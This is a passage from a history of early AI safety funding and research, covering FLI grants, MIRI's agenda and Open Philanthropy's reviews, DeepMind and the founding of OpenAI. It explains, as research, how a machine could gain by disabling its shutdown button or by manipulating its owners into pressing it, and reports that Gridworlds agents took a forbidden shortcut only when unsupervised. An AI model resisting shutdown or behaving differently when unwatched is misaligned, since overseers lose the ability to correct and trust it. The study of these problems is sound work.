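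The sixth award, $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge, was more than four times the size of any other. The centre was to design policies for governments and companies to adopt before machines surpassed people in most domains. Its proposal argued that policy had often come after earlier technologies such as nuclear fission, and that safety measures for superintelligence might take decades to put in place. Bostrom predicted in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that his institute would become the largest group in the world working on the subject.

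The grant was well timed for FHI, whose two large projects were both due to end within a year. It provided $500,000 a year for three years, with each year's funding equal to about two-fifths of FHI's 2014 budget, although FHI was to share it with Cambridge. It also funded the subject FHI most wanted to work on. CSER (2015), the Cambridge partner, described Musk as one of its advisers, so part of his donation went to an institute he was already connected with.

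FLI funded rival approaches to machines that modify themselves. MIRI received $250,000, partly for mathematical work on machines that reason about themselves, and a researcher at Cambridge received $36,750 to build a toy model of a machine that proves its modifications safe before making them. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, received $196,650 for a project whose summary dismissed the proof-based approach as resting on unrealistic assumptions and "not proving much at all". The project would instead let a machine change itself in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supported. The three grants totalled about $480,000, and funding both sides of this fundamental disagreement was sensible when nobody knew which was right.

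### What small grants could do

The competition attracted established researchers. Besides Russell and Dietterich, the winners included Selman; Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI; and Francesca Rossi, president of the other main international AI conference. A young researcher who wanted to work on safety could now point to them as examples. Several had been interested in safety for years, though, and the money gave them a reason to act on that interest. Dietterich and Selman had served on the AAAI panel of 2009, and Weld, who received $200,000 for work on machines that avoid harmful side effects, had published on the subject in the 1990s.

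Open Philanthropy calculated that many of the projects lasted three years and cost an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. An American doctorate also usually takes longer than three years, so a professor could use the money to employ a student for part of the time, buy a term free of teaching or hold a workshop, but not to build a research group. Universities could not count on all three years of support either, because FLI issued most of the multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for recipients to plan their hiring.

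A professor with a small grant and a laboratory full of existing projects may also be tempted to describe the existing work as safety research. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about this. It did not name anyone, and in many cases it is unclear whether a project counts as safety research. Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 to develop methods of reasoning about probabilities with guarantees of accuracy. Such guarantees matter for safety when, for example, a driverless car estimates the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, though a sceptic could call the work ordinary computer science. Open Philanthropy had praised the project in 2015 as an example of a direction it found promising.

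The results are hard to measure. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in, and Open Philanthropy repeated those figures. The list of publications on FLI's website also has 43 entries, but several are technical reports or working papers, and one is dated 2013, before the competition. Some of the work was still substantial, including the Berkeley paper on the two-player game and a paper by Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to stop a learning machine from coming to resist interruption. Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course on "human-compatible" AI in the spring of 2016. That June, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and others held a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's largest conferences, where they could reach researchers who would not have attended a meeting about superintelligence.

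Open Philanthropy's assessment was mixed. Dewey, who had joined its staff by then, thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and probably would not have happened without the grants. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. About eight projects had probably been funded only because of Open Philanthropy's contribution, and six of those had gone fairly well after a year. Lempel thought the contribution had been worth the money, but was less sure that it had been worth his time. Dewey had low confidence in his ratings, which were based on brief reviews. He had also helped to run the competition, but he credited only about a third of the projects, so his ratings were not obviously self-serving.

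The competition may also have influenced much larger funders. The NSF consulted Russell about a call for proposals, and he argued for including language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy suspected that the competition was connected to a new programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but had no evidence of this.

### The second round

Most of the projects had begun by September 2015 and could last up to three years, so the longest were due to end around September 2018. FLI timed its second round to begin that month. In the announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2018), Krakovna described the second round as more narrowly focused than the first, on the safety and strategy of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One winning project studied how machines could work together towards a common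 goal without agreeing beforehand on how to do it.

The Future of Life Institute also became more modest about what research could deliver. In 2015 it asked for AI whose benefits "are guaranteed", but in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* it asked for benefits that "have some guarantees".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million and FLI awarded $2 million, half of what it had held back from Musk's donation in 2015. Applicants received about 4% of the money they requested, compared with 6% in the first round. A professor whose first grant was running out had little chance of getting another from FLI, and no chance if the work was on taxation or the stability of financial markets rather than AGI.

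## MIRI's mathematical agenda and its reviewers, 2014 to 2017

MIRI already had its own research programme when it applied to FLI for money. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the programme on 23 December 2014, ten days before the Puerto Rico conference, along with six supporting papers. Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein wrote the agenda, which MIRI later renamed "Agent Foundations", meaning the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoning agent should decide, learn and accept correction.

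Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued for this kind of work in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by citing an experiment from 2002. Two researchers had set an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing would not be enough for a machine more capable than its designers, who would also need to understand exactly what problem the machine was meant to solve and why it would solve it. Work on the second question would have to wait until such machines existed, but work on the first could start immediately.

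Soares and Fallenstein compared this to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines every possible continuation of the game and works backwards from the end to choose its move. There are far too many continuations for any computer to do this, but programmers can use the description to judge how well their short cuts approximate the ideal player. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

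The analogy is attractive but imperfect, because chess has exact rules and a definite winner, and nobody knew whether reasoning about the real world had an ideal form that a mathematician could write down. Soares and Fallenstein also conceded that engineers had often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but argued that theory should come first where mistakes could kill people. They thought it wiser to risk doing irrelevant work than to leave all the theory to the last minute.

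MIRI's researchers looked for problems that allowed immediate progress, attracted few other researchers, would help in building aligned machines in particular, and were unsafe to hand over to a machine. They left out program verification, one of the main topics in the Puerto Rico priorities, because many people already worked on it. Computer vision could wait, since a capable machine would have its own reasons to improve its sight. But programmers could not safely leave research on preventing deception to a machine that had reason to deceive them.

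### The problems on the list

One of the agenda's six topics was how a machine should model a world that contains the machine itself. The standard mathematical account of learning places the learner outside the world it observes, but a real machine runs on hardware it can alter or damage. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the renamed version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine whose goal is to make diamond, defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the machine learns a better theory of physics in which atoms are not basic, it has to work out what counts as diamond.

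MIRI's agenda included decision theory because a machine has to compare possible actions, only one of which it will take. Suppose two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The copies cannot affect each other, so under the usual analysis each should betray the other. Yet they are bound to make the same choice, so they would do better to cooperate. Nobody had a satisfactory general theory of such cases, especially those in which the other player is only a near copy.

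Another topic was how a machine could trust a more intelligent successor. The machine cannot work out everything the successor would do, because then the successor would not be more intelligent, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. Gödel's theorem obstructs the obvious way of doing so, as the Puerto Rico document also noted.

Value learning was the problem of getting a machine to acquire the right goals. A machine told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on, even if it understood what its designers meant. People similarly understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares and Fallenstein thought a machine would have to learn values from examples, but examples can mislead it. If they show happy people labelled "good", the machine may conclude that it should build mechanical dolls that imitate happiness.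 It would need to notice that the examples do not distinguish people from dolls, and ask which its designers meant.

The remaining two topics, corrigibility and logical uncertainty, produced MIRI's best-known work of the period.

### Why a machine would disable its off button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea of a corrigible machine, one that accepts correction, in *Corrigibility* (2015), and the Puerto Rico priorities took up the idea. They studied a deliberately simple case in which a machine's creators want to turn it off by pressing a button.

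Suppose a machine scores one point for every paperclip it makes, and will make 100 if nobody stops it. Its owners have begun to think this is too many, and there is a 40% chance that they will press its shutdown button before it starts. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 100 = 60 points. If it disables the button, which takes effort that would have earned 5 points, it is certain to score 95. The scoring rule therefore gives it a reason to disable the button, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of its owners.

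An obvious fix is to award the machine points for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The table shows its expected score for three sizes of award, assuming that the effort of tricking the owners into pressing the button lowers the score by 5 points.

| Award for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button | Tricks the owners into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 | −5 |
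| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 120 | 108 | 95 | 115 |

If the award for being switched off is 120, the machine scores highest by frightening its owners into switching it off. An award of 100, the same as it would have scored by carrying on, removes the incentives both to cause a shutdown and to prevent one. If interfering with the button didn't lower the machine's score, no other award would remove both.

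This is the idea behind "utility indifference", a technique proposed by Armstrong at FHI. Its weakness is that an indifferent machine has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire breaks and mending it takes one point off the machine's score, its expected score is 99 if it mends the wire and 100 if it doesn't. For the same reason, if it builds other machines to help it, it gains nothing by connecting them to the button. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would shut down on request, would neither prevent nor provoke the request, and would pass this behaviour on to anything it built. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all these requirements.

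Soares and Fallenstein also doubted that other fixes would work. A machine that is uncertain about values and learns them by watching people would still have reason to resist programmers who tried to fix a flaw in how it learned. Penalties for deceiving people would encourage the machine to find manipulations that fell outside the programmers' definition of deception. They wanted a machine that had no reason to deceive anyone.

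The problem still interests philosophers. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends roughly the arrangement in the last row of the table, in which the machine's goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that it would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein accepts that this is a major challenge but argues that it is less serious than they thought.

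### Logical induction

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that it has not worked out. Ordinary probability theory deals with missing information, but it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The definition of π settles its 10¹⁰⁰th digit, so the theory requires the probability that this digit is 7 to be either 0 or 1. Nobody can calculate the digit, though, and a sensible person would say one in ten. A machine faces this kind of uncertainty constantly when it predicts what a piece of software will do or what a plan will lead to.

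A good method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements should be consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It should also learn from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π it gives each possible value of a later digit a one-in-ten chance. In April 2016 MIRI published two papers, each presenting a method that met one of these requirements. The simple methods for meeting the two requirements turned out to be incompatible.

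*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, met both demands with a single rule based on a stock market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that every statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time. The rule considers only traders who risk a limited amount and whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

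Suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "this digit of π is 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell it one, wait until somebody has computed the digit, and then sell it a share in another digit. The trader has to pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, so the average profit is 20 cents a share, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor therefore has to lower its price towards 10 cents. It also cannot keep pricing a statement and its negation at 60 cents each, because a trader who sold both would collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1.

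Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy the rule, and that any algorithm that does, called a logical inductor, has many desirable properties. It learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and learns to trust its own reasoning. This self-trust mattered for the problem of successors, where Gödel's theorem obstructs reasoners that rely only on proof.

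But the rule forbids only unlimited profits, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong for a very long time if it eventually improves. Anyone acting on its prices today cannot tell whether they are good yet. The algorithm shows that such a reasoner is possible, but it is far too slow to use. The result also does not settle how a machine should choose between actions or what it should value. Soares wrote that it had suggested new ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage.

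### A second agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would also work on machine learning. In July it introduced the new agenda, "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", and said it would divide its time about equally between this and its existing agenda (*New paper*, 2016).

Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems that almost any advanced machine would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. Their agenda therefore gave little specific guidance for the case in which advanced AI came soon, from methods that companies already used. Taylor and colleagues (2016) addressed that case in a new agenda, which asked how to keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems became more intelligent and autonomous. It surveyed eight research areas. Some concerned giving a system the right objective, and others preventing large side effects when the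 objective was slightly wrong. Machine learning researchers, who had shown little interest in logical uncertainty, were already interested in many of these areas.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, which had helped to fund FLI's competition, considered a grant to MIRI in 2016. In explaining its decision, Open Philanthropy wrote that few people outside MIRI had the background to judge the work, so it organised an unusually thorough review.

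MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on machines that reason about systems like themselves. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional staff were likely to achieve, so at its request the selection favoured work by newer staff. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student read the papers, as did four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and grant-makers then discussed it for a day.

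*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which Beckstead, who led the investigation, described the questions. He asked the academics whether the results were new, how hard they were to obtain, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction, but he did not ask them about AI risk. The advisers had to judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would make AI safer.

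Most reviewers found the work competent but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce roughly the same body of work in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It was much less sure about the agenda's potential than about MIRI's progress.

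The individual reviews, which Open Philanthropy published without names in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), show that a reviewer could admire a paper's technical quality and still doubt its relevance to safety. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software in which a logical system could reason about programs that check proofs, including proofs about other such programs. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they thought future machines would probably rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs. Another adviser rated it about as promising as other safety research, including the proposals to FLI.

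A professor who read "Inductive Coherence", one of the April papers on logical uncertainty, pointed out that its algorithm would take impossibly long to run and saw no reason to want the particular properties it guaranteed. An adviser objected that a machine that will eventually reason perfectly may still be dangerous now, because it can be certain of something false as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. This objection also applies to logical induction. The adviser added that a machine that misses a pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is.

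The review was hardly a fair test of MIRI's best work, because logical induction was still confidential and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. The review also left out a game theory paper that Soares had suggested and expected outside reviewers to like most. The four advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a rival list of problems for machine learning researchers, so they were partly comparing MIRI's approach with their own. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest and had collaborated with MIRI, was the most optimistic of the four.

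Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of the review. It still gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It thought its judgement might be wrong, in which case the money could do great good, since few traditional funders would support such unusual work. It valued having some researchers who were pessimistic about standard approaches and looked for ways those approaches could fail. It also wanted to recognise that MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

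Open Philanthropy chose the size of the grant partly for the signal it would send. It felt it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on an amount similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the field. It did not want to appear to endorse MIRI fully. It worried, among other things, that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it.

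### MIRI's reply

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. Soares agreed that neither April paper was compelling on its own. He thought they were valuable because they showed that two kinds of good reasoning conflicted, which had led to logical induction. He didn't think it mattered much that the algorithms were slow, because earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer. He also thought the remark about rules of thumb missed the point, since a rule of thumb that approximates an unsound method will probably be unsound too.

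An adviser had suggested that MIRI study faults in real learning systems, such as a popular algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares thought this was good research but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway. He traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought a highly capable machine would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

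Before the review, Yudkowsky had explained that he saw the important progress as moving from jokes about who should hold the off switch to recognising that nobody could yet design a safe one. He thought Armstrong's first proposal had failed completely, but that people had learned from it what the problem was. He expected the eventual solutions to be so simple that a reviewer would think they had been obvious. By this standard, a lack of impressive mathematics is only weak evidence against MIRI.

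Soares had also predicted the reviews. For "Inductive Coherence", he gave a 60% chance that outsiders would be indifferent and only a 20% chance that the advisers would think it was good progress on AI risk. Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's view that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The predictions were honest and fairly accurate, but they left a donor in a difficult position. If experts can't recognise good work without long conversations with the people who did it, the donor has to rely largely on the judgement of the organisation asking for money.

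### The larger grant and the end of the programme

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but before then, in October 2017, it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This raised its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million, about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Second, it had made several more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

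One favourable review is slight evidence for more than doubling a grant, particularly as most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But Open Philanthropy claimed only that this unusual research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and one well-qualified enthusiast is better evidence of that than of the research succeeding. It later added $2,652,500 over two years, seeing much the same advantages and drawbacks as before.

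MIRI's work then became harder for outsiders to judge. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI staff member, said in an online question-and-answer session that he mostly worked on technical research that MIRI did not disclose by default.

In 2013 MIRI gave up publicity to concentrate on mathematics. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. By then it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines smarter than people.

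## OpenAI, DeepMind and safety research inside companies

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the four advisers who had assessed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, were working at OpenAI by early 2017. Musk and others had started the laboratory at the end of 2015. Companies owned most of the computers that could train the largest neural networks, so anyone who expected deep learning to lead soon to transformative AI had a good reason to join one.

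The case for doing safety research inside companies is mostly practical. Some faults appear only in capable systems, and outsiders can't study a system that a company keeps private. Engineers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if a colleague has already made it work on their own software. Only the people who run a leading laboratory can decide to hold a system back for more testing.

But a careful laboratory is still a competitor. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this objection mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI report of 2013. In their model, each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, and the chance that its machine causes a disaster is 1 − s. Suppose the leading team has a skill of 0.9 and its only rival, which takes no precautions, has 0.4.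 The leader can set s at almost 0.5 and still win. If a third team joins with a skill of 0.8 and also takes no precautions, the leader must keep s just under 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster rises from about 50% to about 90%.

In the model, precautions always slow a team down and finishing first matters enormously, but either assumption could be wrong. The founders of a new laboratory can also reply that somebody else would have closed the gap anyway. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the race as it would have gone without them.

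### DeepMind's ethics board and safety team

DeepMind's founders tried to protect safety by contract. One founder, Shane Legg, had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million or so, the press reported that the founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google and DeepMind did not publish the names of the board's members, and journalists were still asking who they were three years later.

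The journalist Hal Hodson gave the fullest account of the arrangement in 2019, in *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence*. He reported that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, and that it gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Other journalists have reported that the board met at SpaceX in 2015 with Musk present, a few months before he helped to found a rival laboratory. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, without success. No decision by the board is publicly known, so outsiders cannot judge whether it restrained anyone.

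DeepMind was more open about its technical research. In 2016 it began hiring a safety team, whose early members included Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, and Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI. The team wrote a paper with OpenAI on learning from human preferences, and in November 2017 it published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight simple games that test for different kinds of unsafe behaviour. In one game, a program has to reach a goal and loses points for taking a short cut, but only when a supervisor is present. The researchers wanted it to avoid the short cut at all times, but two standard learning programs learned to take it whenever the supervisor was away.

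A student could have run these games on modest equipment, so they are poor evidence that safety researchers need a company's computers. They better support the argument about colleagues, because the team designed them for the kind of learning program that DeepMind's other researchers built every day.

### A billion dollars, mostly promised

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. They announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Musk co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, who came from Google, led the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer.

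The founders also wrote that AI should be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", according to the text that Conn (2015) reprinted for FLI the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's own copy now reads "as possible", without "safely".

A nonprofit has no shareholders to press for an early release. Altman proposed a further safeguard in an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied that the structure didn't "seem optimal", partly because staff would receive a salary from the nonprofit and stock in Y Combinator. He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

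*Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) named Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Peter Thiel, who had also given to MIRI, among OpenAI's backers. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) noted that the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the billion in the next few years.

The $1 billion figure was chosen partly to impress. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) said that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and quoted an email in which Musk called for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". Musk suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, including a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The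 total of roughly $135 million is about a seventh of the pledge.

When Musk first sued in 2024, his lawyers said he had given OpenAI more than $44 million, but Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) and other reports of the trial give $38 million. Either amount is between a quarter and a third of the donations OpenAI received.

### The case for openness, and the replies

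OpenAI's founders promised to make any advances public, as Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*. The Next Web added that the laboratory would share its patents publicly. Musk and Altman defended this openness as a safety measure in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. They argued that if only one company has an extremely powerful machine, whoever runs it may be able to dominate everyone else. If many people have such machines, the well-meaning majority can restrain the few who would misuse them, much as they do in ordinary life.

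Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote a widely read blog, replied within a week in an essay, "Should AI Be Open?". He pointed out that the argument works only if the machines do what their owners want. If nobody has solved the problem of control, giving everyone a machine lets anyone cause an accident. And if a machine can go from ordinary ability to far beyond human ability within days, the well-meaning majority will have no time to respond. A careful group that publishes its methods also loses the lead that would have let it work slowly.

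Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in the journal Global Policy in 2017, distinguished several things a laboratory might be open about. He thought it was plausibly good for laboratories to share their safety techniques and be open about their goals. He also thought sharing code and scientific results would probably help people in the short term, because useful applications would spread sooner. Later, it could narrow the gap between competitors, and a laboratory with a small lead would risk losing it by adopting a safety measure that slowed its system down. But Bostrom also saw that secrecy makes it easier for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and he did not reach an overall verdict.

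OpenAI's leaders accepted part of this criticism in private almost at once, although the public had heard only the case for openness. In January 2016, after a correspondent had sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that they need not share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI cites this as proof that Musk never expected it to publish everything. A one-word reply is weak evidence of a considered view, but he clearly didn't object.

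### The quarrel of 2017

Most of the known messages about the break between Musk and his co-founders come from OpenAI, which published them in 2024 while defending itself against his lawsuit. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, blacked out parts of them and wrote the headings. The messages are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but OpenAI used the headings to argue its case and in places claimed more than the messages show.

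The quarrel began over the cost of computing. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Previously, extra machines had let a laboratory run more experiments at once but had not made a single large experiment any faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, in one experiment a hundred times larger than before. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger to compete.

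On 12 July he told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially after that, though he believed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI later said everyone understood that it would need "billions of dollars per year", which is a stronger claim than his. Musk did write of "billions per year", but in December 2018, after he had left.

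Sutskever also listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, more GPUs, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None of the four was safety research. Musk had already called for "a high sense of urgency" in February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, because he feared that DeepMind would reach AGI first. These emails are better evidence for the objection about racing than any model could be, because they show the founders of a laboratory meant to make AI safe planning how to outspend its rivals.

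Several people contributed to the idea of a for-profit OpenAI. Musk had suggested something like it in 2015. On 13 July 2017 Brockman wrote in a text message that Musk now thought the nonprofit form might no longer be right, and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI as a possible reason "to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. In September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

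They fell out over who would control it. Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, wrote on 4 September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the shares. In its heading for this period, OpenAI says he demanded "absolute control". Musk wrote in an email on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI quotes only the first half of that sentence in its summary. Musk had in mind a board that would grow to 12 or 16 members, and calculated that he would have a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

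Sutskever and Brockman doubted that Musk's control would be temporary. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he feared that Demis Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and thought it foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main aim. They admitted that they had not challenged Musk earlier because the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions.

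Musk answered within minutes. He wrote that the others could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The exchange helps both sides, because Musk told the others to remain a nonprofit, but only after he had failed to get a for-profit on his terms.

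In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. Brockman replied that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and work harder on safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Brockman also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Musk left the board in February. According to OpenAI, Hoffman had paid for salaries and operations while Musk was withholding his money.

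At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that OpenAI was started partly to keep AGI out of any one person's control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said that he had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. His lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early years, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI called such extracts cherry-picked. Together, the messages show fairly clearly that Musk accepted a for-profit company in principle and wanted to control it at the start, but not that he would have accepted the company OpenAI became.

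### From capped profits to the courtroom

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that addressed the race to build AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project, and to help it, if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would itself judge when the promise applied, and a laboratory that has raised money from investors will not find it easy to stop competing.

OpenAI started to raise money from investors in March 2019 through a new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The board could also cancel all equity if safety required it, according to a message OpenAI published about Musk's complaints in 2022. This was a serious attempt to attract capital without giving investors final control, although the cap would limit their returns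 only if the company was extraordinarily successful.

OpenAI later removed the cap, and Musk claimed that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led it to do so. In 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit controls the corporation and owns about a quarter of it. Musk's lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion.

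Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he claimed he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said he had attached no conditions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear and sent the case to trial.

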